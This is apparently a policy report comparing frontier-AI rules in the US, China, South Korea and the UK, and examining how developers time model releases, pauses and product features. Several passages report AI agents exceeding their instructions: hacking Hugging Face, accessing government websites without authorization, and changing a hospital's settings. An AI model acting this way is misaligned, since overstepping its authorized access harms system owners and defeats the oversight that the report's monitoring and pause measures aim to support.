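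Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A state chatbot law that companies could satisfy only by retraining their models might fail for the same reason. The Future of Privacy Forum also found the line between development and deployment hard to draw, but thought a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve.

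The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The act would displace the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws but leave most other state AI laws in place.

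The word "new" in the clause could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states adopt after the act passes, in which case existing state laws would survive. The three areas also do not clearly include a state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases or a state power to shut down a model, so California might be able to adopt the shutdown power it proposed in November. The clause covers state certification and approval requirements aimed at catastrophic risk, so it would probably block a state licensing regime.

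The preemption clause could also create a temporary gap in the law, because it has no delayed start, while developers would get up to a year to publish a federal framework and the Commerce Department would get up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the clause displaced the existing state laws, the invented developer might go most of a year without a legal duty to maintain a safety framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

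### Campaign money and the new Congress

AI companies and their critics both spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national standard and opposes strict state laws. Public First, founded by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one, supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. Both groups therefore had money from people or companies with a commercial interest in the rules.

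Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. The news site Transformer said in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also said that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

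Democratic leaders will choose which bills reach a vote, but most bills will still need some Republican support in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants to limit state AI laws. Any federal law will therefore probably have to include some preemption. Democrats can bargain to keep it narrow, because the state laws stay in force if Congress passes nothing.

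## Releasing a model in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Before the public could use its model, the hypothetical developer would have to pass the internet regulator's review in China and complete a risk assessment in South Korea. It would have no AI-specific duties in the United Kingdom. China's review is the strictest of these requirements, but it mainly concerns the content of a model's answers, so a dangerous model could still pass.

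### Filing a chatbot in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those of foreign companies, but do not cover research or internal use. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which include almost any public chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

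On paper this is only a filing duty, and the older algorithm rules that the measures refer to allow ten working days after launch. In practice the regulator also expects a separate filing for the generative service itself, and companies wait for it to accept that filing before they launch. The system therefore works much like licensing:

1. The company, or an assessor it hires, tests the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards.
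2. It sends the regulator's provincial office an assessment report, the user agreement, its rules for annotating data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and question the model themselves.
4. The national office makes the final decision. If it accepts the filing, the service joins a public list and must display its filing number.

An app that merely calls a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

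A technical document from February 2024 set the pass marks, and a national standard built on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document asks for these results:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
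| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Legitimate questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row keeps a company from passing by making its model refuse everything about politics or history.

A list of 31 risks defines what is "acceptable". Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining state power or national unity, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, infringements of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list has no entry for biological weapons or loss of control. Providers should, under another part of the document, pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make such weapons, but there is no test for these dangers. The pass marks would be too lenient for them, because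 a regulator who can tolerate 100 forbidden opinions in 1,000 answers could not tolerate a working recipe for a nerve agent among them.

China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, which suggests that Chinese companies have learned how to pass its review. By the end of 2025, it had also registered 435 apps.

A foreign developer would have a harder time because it would need a Chinese entity, and telecommunications rules restrict foreign ownership of many online services. It also couldn't easily reach the public through a Chinese partner's app, because the 2024 document requires services built on another company's model to use one that has been through the filing. Apple turned to Alibaba's models for its iPhones in China. The hypothetical developer would probably have to license its technology to a Chinese company, which would need the weights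 or a local copy of the model. The developer would then give up much of its control over the technology and the model.

### Labels and frontier risk

Since September 1, 2025, Chinese rules have also required two kinds of label on AI-generated content. One is a visible or audible notice that AI made the text, image, recording or video. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the item. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users when they find it or otherwise suspect that AI made the content. A provider may supply a file without the visible or audible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labeling, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Labels help against impersonation and false news but not against hacking by AI models.

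China has added little on frontier risk to its rules for public release. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, calls for stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't specify any tests for developers to run. The courts may push developers to do more. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of generative AI services are liable for harm only if they are at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. That gives a company selling agents a reason to test them, though no official would see the results before launch.

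### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed expanding China's catalog of export-controlled technologies. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* explains that exporters cannot export a prohibited technology and need a license for a restricted one, while for most others they only have to file the contract. The draft would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Of those 40, 23 concern AI.

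The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for national defense or critical information systems. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could fall into the restricted group. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters, though the draft names no models.

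Parameter count is a cruder measure than training compute. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold. If the Chinese draft counts all parameters, as the examples suggest, it would restrict that model but miss a smaller one trained with far more compute. The capability test might catch the smaller model, depending on how officials apply it.

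The draft covers deployment of a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A customer in Brazil could keep sending prompts to a server in China, but a Brazilian company that wanted to run the same model on its own servers might have to wait for a license. In the Fable 5 dispute, the United States never settled whether online use should be treated differently from a transfer of the model.

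China's export controls don't cover technology that is already public, so anyone may keep copying the Chinese open-weight models now on the internet. A new model isn't public before its release, so the developer of a restricted one would presumably need a license to publish it. The commerce ministry promises a simplified procedure for open-source exports.

Public comment closed on November 15. Since October 16, exporters have had to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relies on an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The speed of these registrations suggests that Beijing does not plan to stop open releases for now, although the companies' existing models were already available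 abroad. In July, Reuters reported that officials were discussing a stricter measure that would limit foreign access to the most advanced models.

The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, and it mentions systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The filing rules barely address frontier risks of this kind. But an export license protects only people outside China, because a Chinese company could offer the same model at home once it had passed the content tests.

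### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, supports the industry and also imposes duties on companies. They must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, ensure human oversight and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible.

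The third set concerns frontier models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Under the implementing decree, whether it applies also depends on how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said that no model anywhere yet met all the criteria. The hypothetical developer's model meets the compute threshold, so the company should ask the Ministry of Science and ICT about the other criteria.

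If the model qualifies, the company must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. The company does not need the ministry's approval to release the model. A foreign company of this size must also appoint a representative in South Korea, because its annual revenue meets the threshold of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million).

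The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which the invented developer earns in less than six minutes. It applies only to a company that fails to tell users about the AI, fails to appoint a representative or disobeys an order from the ministry. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore be fined only if it then disobeyed an order to comply. The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation matters more than the fine, especially for a company that does not want a public fight with a government.

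The ministry has hardly used these powers so far, because it suspended fines for at least the first year and limited investigations to exceptional cases, such as deaths. Shim (2026) reports in Newspim that the cloud company AWS considers this emphasis on guidance a useful model for other countries. AWS has an interest in this approach because it sells AI services in South Korea and would be subject to stricter enforcement.

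The grace period ends in January 2027, and companies say they are not ready. In December, the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it, arguing that fines would cause confusion while detailed criteria remain unsettled. Small companies and start-ups had similar complaints, according to ETNews' report on the request (2026). Industry had already objected in July to the vague definition of high-impact AI, according to Edaily's review of the law's first six months (2026).

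Others think the law protects the public too little. ZDNet Korea's *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (2026) covers a November event at which Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, spoke about gaps in the act. One criticism was that the act lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and how victims get redress when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident. Both complaints come partly from the same vagueness, and a longer grace period would help only if the ministry used the time to write clearer criteria. There is a stronger case for starting the frontier duties on time, since they fall on a handful of large companies that already do similar work for California and the EU.

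### British regulators and voluntary testing

The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier models. It relies on existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, Ofcom for online safety and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks. British data protection law sets a maximum penalty of £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the invented developer that comes to $80 million, more than its maximum fine under the EU AI Act. But the penalty is for mishandling personal data, so it would not apply to a developer just because its model is very good at hacking.

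The UK laws that cover AI mostly apply once somebody puts a system to use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no UK regulator can test a model before release or block one it considers too dangerous. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), adds that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their models, even though those businesses are often less able to find or fix a flaw.

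The British government's expertise in frontier risk is concentrated in the AI Security Institute, a state research body that evaluates advanced models and develops safeguards. Developers work with it voluntarily, and it has no statutory powers. If the institute found that the invented developer's model could help make a biological weapon, it could warn the company and ministers, but it could not delay the launch. The company would still benefit from letting the institute test the model, because skilled testers might find a serious jailbreak before criminals did. The company should first check whether taking part in the American review limits what it may share with a foreign government.

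Pressure for a UK statute has grown. The government had promised a bill on the most powerful models, but a witness told Parliament in October 2025 that consultation on the bill was running late and that it would be narrow, covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

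Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. The bill would ban some uses and require advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. That would be a licensing regime, though one designed more for profiling, biometrics and automated decisions than for cyberattacks. In its reply on November 20, the government stressed the role of existing regulators.

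That reply is partly convincing for a hiring tool, which an equality or data protection regulator can investigate. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single industry. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centers and outside IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not fill this gap either. If the invented developer's model changed settings at a hospital in Leeds, the hospital would apparently have to report it under the bill, but the company that had lost control of the model might not have to.

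### The proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The United Kingdom will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes G20 members will accept the compact at their summit that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

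Burnham wants agreement on such principles before a British AI bill and has given no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for that order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a company that disliked a British rule could withhold its model from Britain, a fairly small market. A common standard across the G20, which includes the United States, China, South Korea and the EU, would be much harder to avoid.

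But G20 declarations do not bind members, so each country would still have to pass its own law. A British bill that waited for the summit could hardly take effect before 2028, and Burnham conceded that governments might have to act sooner. The AI Security Institute's advice also supports acting sooner. It told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). South Korea and the EU did not wait for a global agreement, and if Britain already had a law on incident reports, Burnham could ask other countries to copy it.

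Incident reporting may be the compact's best early prospect. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a channel in September to tell each other about serious AI incidents. This suggests that governments can agree to share warnings even while competing over AI.

### Comparing the three systems

| | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse release | Yes, by not accepting the filing | No advance approval; the ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | None specific to AI models |
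| Main harms addressed | Forbidden content, discrimination, infringement of personal rights | Danger to life, safety and basic rights; undisclosed AI | Misuse of data, discrimination and harms in particular industries; frontier risks only through voluntary tests |
| What the public learns | Which services have filed; which content AI made | When a product uses AI; which content AI made | What developers and the AI Security Institute choose to publish |
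| Open weights | Filing when someone offers a public service; draft export license for the most advanced models | No general exemption above the compute threshold | No special restriction |

Unlike California, none of the three countries requires developers to publish a safety framework. The Chinese regulator receives extensive documentation but publishes little more than the model's name and filing number. The Korean ministry receives the risk assessment, which is the document outsiders would most like to read. British officials may know a great deal about a model from voluntary testing, but the law gives the public no right to the results. A developer that already publishes a safety framework in California could post the same document in all three countries with almost no extra work.

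Open weights weaken all these systems because no regulator can recall them. Britain's voluntary testing of the leading closed models also gives less time to prepare than it used to. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital in Leeds or Seoul therefore has perhaps half a year to prepare between the release of the first closed model with a new hacking skill and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Of these three governments, only China's has proposed a license that could delay the open-weight release.

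## Deciding when to release a model

No law in the United States or the EU sets a model's release date. The developer decides whether to announce the model, who gets access first, which test results to publish and when to withdraw it. The US government can interfere with these choices, as it did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but only once it knows that the model exists, which it usually learns from the developer.

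### What the developer knows first

A developer can keep a finished model secret for months. California requires no public report on a model until its release, and the state may receive confidential summaries of internal risk only once a quarter.

The developer also picks the first users, who gain weeks of access that their competitors lack and may be the only outsiders able to confirm or dispute the company's claims about the model. Test summaries are required, but the developer decides which tests to run, how long the model may work on each task and which version to test. It can also choose to withdraw an online model if its contracts allow it.

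These choices give a developer an information advantage over legislators. Suppose the invented developer finishes training on January 10, 2027, and two weeks later its tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. A congressional committee holds a hearing on a bill about cyber testing on March 2, and the company plans to launch the model on April 20. Its executives can testify knowing what the model does and when everyone else will find out, while the committee knows only about the models already on the market. The executives could brief members privately, but they would choose which results to show. None of this would be illegal as long as they told the truth.

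Officials had a similar problem in June 2026. Bullock writes that the Fable 5 jailbreak apparently surprised the government, which had to scramble to respond.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published a version less than a tenth of that size and held back the full one, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full weights in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published a copy of similar size.

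Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Some researchers called OpenAI's delay in releasing it a publicity stunt that kept others from checking the company's results. The episode made people both familiar with staged release and suspicious of it, but the argument stayed mostly among researchers and technology journalists. Anthropic's Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with ChatGPT, which it released on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". Programmers could already pay to use similar models from OpenAI, so the main change was that anyone could now try one by typing a question. More than a million people signed up within five days. The following March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate panel that the government should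 license the most capable models.

The launch of ChatGPT probably strengthened the EU's rules on general-purpose models but did not start them. EU governments had been working on such rules since 2021, and they adopted their common position six days after the launch, too soon for it to have had much influence. The European Parliament added stricter duties in June 2023 and named ChatGPT in its announcement as an example of what they would cover. Negotiators agreed on the rules a year after the launch.

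### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking capabilities. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". Partners included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

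Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos but published hundreds of pages about it. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an explainer based on those pages, describes how the model built websites that could write to the most protected part of a visitor's operating system, even on a fully updated computer. Most people who wanted to judge the model had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

That dependence made some observers suspicious. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered his title's question with "50/50".

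The British government's AI Security Institute did get access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished the skill of finding a flaw in software from that of writing an exploit, the code that uses a known flaw to break in.

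The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because testers had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Wider access would probably have corrected that mistake sooner.

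It was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

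Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Settling the question would require giving an older model the same code and budget, but the public evidence included no such comparison.

### From Mythos to federal policy

Before April, the Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, according to Bullock. Its position then changed quickly, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new models before release "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) recounts. In May, Trump pulled a draft order on early review hours before the signing ceremony, and on June 2 he signed a milder version.

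The order came exactly eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, but that timing is weak evidence that Mythos prompted it. The order's content is better evidence, because under the order models are tested only for cyber skills, the ability that had made Mythos famous. However, the idea of an FDA-style review was not new, and IAPS notes that models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025. GPT-5.5 would have given officials a similar reason to act. Mythos therefore probably explains why the order came in the spring of 2026 and focused on hacking, but some kind of federal review might have come anyway.

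The link between the Mythos announcement and legislation is better documented. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and according to Bullock, she wrote that the announcement had motivated her to support the Great American AI Act. Politicians' accounts of their motives can be self-serving, but hers fits the sequence of events.

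Anthropic could not control the results of this attention. It had wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable 5 shutdown "the worst version" of a licensing regime.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September. On August 7, it said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber skill in OpenAI's framework, and it stopped Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls (Cailian Press, *OpenAI Announces Another Pause in Frontier Training?*, 2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

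On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring would add about 20 percent to the monitored models' computing use. According to Liu (2026), in Yicai's *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, Altman said the pause would affect later releases but not the next one. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

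OpenAI's September pause covered training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

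As routine precautions, OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safeguards for AI in Development* (2026).

Anthropic announced several measures on November 30. It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company could delay it further if safety and security had not improved enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety work, while keeping its current models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays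 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Finally, it promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

The six-week training delay may slow AI progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. But the estimate measures only lost time, and better security and alignment could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule.

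The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it as AI research sped up. Lifland projects that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

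Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) describes being almost speechless at the "inadequacy" of 14 days.

### Caution, marketing or influence

A company might delay a model because it fears the consequences, because a dangerous product attracts attention, or because it wants to shape upcoming laws. These motives can coexist, but they predict different behavior.

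| Explanation | Timing | Cost to the company | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | After an incident or a bad test result | Substantial if the danger is serious | Enough for outsiders to check the danger and the remedy |
| Marketing | Before a launch, funding round or share sale | Small, or repaid by publicity | Impressive abilities with few details |
| Influence over rules | Before a vote, hearing or meeting with officials | Small compared with the value of favorable rules | Evidence that supports the company's proposals |

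The timing of OpenAI's pauses fits caution best. The August pause followed the Hugging Face hack and the warning about Astra, and the September pause followed further unauthorized behavior by agents. The pauses also came close to political events, but there was so much AI politics in 2026 that almost any date would have fallen near a bill or a meeting. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported the August announcement alongside a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met Trump.

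The timing of Anthropic's November announcement better fits an attempt to influence legislation than one to impress investors. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. The announcement appeared weeks before a new Congress, in an essay that proposed five principles for federal legislation, and Amodei described the company's actions as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". If Anthropic had mainly wanted to impress investors, it would have done better to announce the measures before it sold shares to the public. It announced them less than two weeks after the sale, although a newly listed company still cares about its share price.

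It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. It paused training when investors were already disappointed with its growth. Its revenue had risen 18 percent in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion for the same period, according to Liu. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to spend computing power on the new monitoring. However, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. During such a shortage, pausing a training run also frees chips for paying customers.

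The hypothetical developer would lose about $115 million if it held back for six weeks a finished model that would have brought in half its revenue. Anthropic's training delay probably cost less relative to its size, because the company had not yet trained the model and kept selling its existing ones. Moving 100 technical employees was a more visible sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contrasted this with growing criticism from the AI safety community. The rise suggests that investors expected the measures to cost little, but it does not show that Anthropic acted for publicity.

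Anthropic's disclosures are the best evidence that Mythos was not only marketing. The company published detailed results and let a government institute test the model, and Epoch AI found that the jump in exploit skills was real. OpenAI's August pause was harder to check. Liu reports that some commentators considered the company's security tests opaque and wondered whether "safety" might become an excuse for disappointing training runs. OpenAI promised a technical report, but at the time outsiders could not tell whether the pause was for safety or because of a disappointing training run.

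Anthropic has since committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which should make its claims easier to check. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) announced the commitment in September, and by November the company had begun working with evaluators. Evaluators who can see unfinished models and report incidents could contradict the company, a risk it would avoid if it only wanted publicity.

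A company can try to influence the law without trying to weaken it. Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws and says that complying with an AI statute should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that only wanted easy rules would probably have asked for the opposite. The proposals could still favor large laboratories like Anthropic over small ones.

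Pressure from employees may be another reason for the delays. OpenAI's more cautious tone in September followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to Siddiqui. Once the July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had grown to 1,386 signatures, a company that ignored such concerns risked losing people it could not easily replace. At a staff meeting, Altman responded in part by raising the idea of a joint pause with rivals, though competition law may limit such agreements.

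The hypothetical developer could make its release decision more credible by setting the conditions before it sees the test results. For example, it might promise to offer the model only to security teams until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's safeguards block a stated share of attacks, and to let that laboratory publish its findings. The promise would be enforceable if the developer included it in its California safety framework.

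## Adding, limiting or withholding product features

After release, a developer can still affect regulation by adding a control, changing a default (the setting that applies unless the user changes it) or forbidding certain uses in its terms. Parental controls that a company builds before any law requires them can give legislators a model to copy. A new sign-up page may persuade a regulator to lift an order. A company can also withhold a feature from one market and blame the rules there, hoping that disappointed customers will complain to their representatives.

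### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing personal data through ChatGPT. According to Liguori and Foco, the Garante acted after a data breach exposed personal data and chat queries, and it faulted OpenAI for failing to provide an information notice. It also questioned the legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

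In April the Garante set out conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its data processing before people signed up, make new users declare that they were adults, and put returning users through an age gate. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, two days before the deadline (Chan, 2023). It had added an online opt-out form, a longer privacy policy and a "welcome back" page, and it applied changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

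OpenAI could meet the conditions this quickly because they concerned notices, forms and account settings, not the model itself. The harder question of whether OpenAI had lawfully trained ChatGPT on personal data was left for the investigation.

In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI called "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts that a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. PPC Land reported that the judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point. The law firm ADVANT Nctm adds that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it never decided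 whether the training was lawful. The fine was annulled after three years of proceedings, whereas the emergency order had changed the product within a month.

### Features withheld from Europe

In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Meta AI. The Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the EU, had asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that without this data it could offer only a second-rate product. In July it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licenses for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, and later for Llama 4, denied rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built on the models.

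Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025, nine months after the postponement, with text features only and without training on Europeans' data. Meta began training on their public posts that May, after improving its notices and making its objection form easier to use. The privacy law had not changed, but regulators had clarified how they interpreted it.

In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU because the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that endangered privacy and security. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones on March 31, 2025. The act had not changed in the meantime, but Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish versions the same day, so translation may explain part of the wait. When Apple called for the act's repeal in September 2025, it was still withholding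 some other features from the EU, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac.

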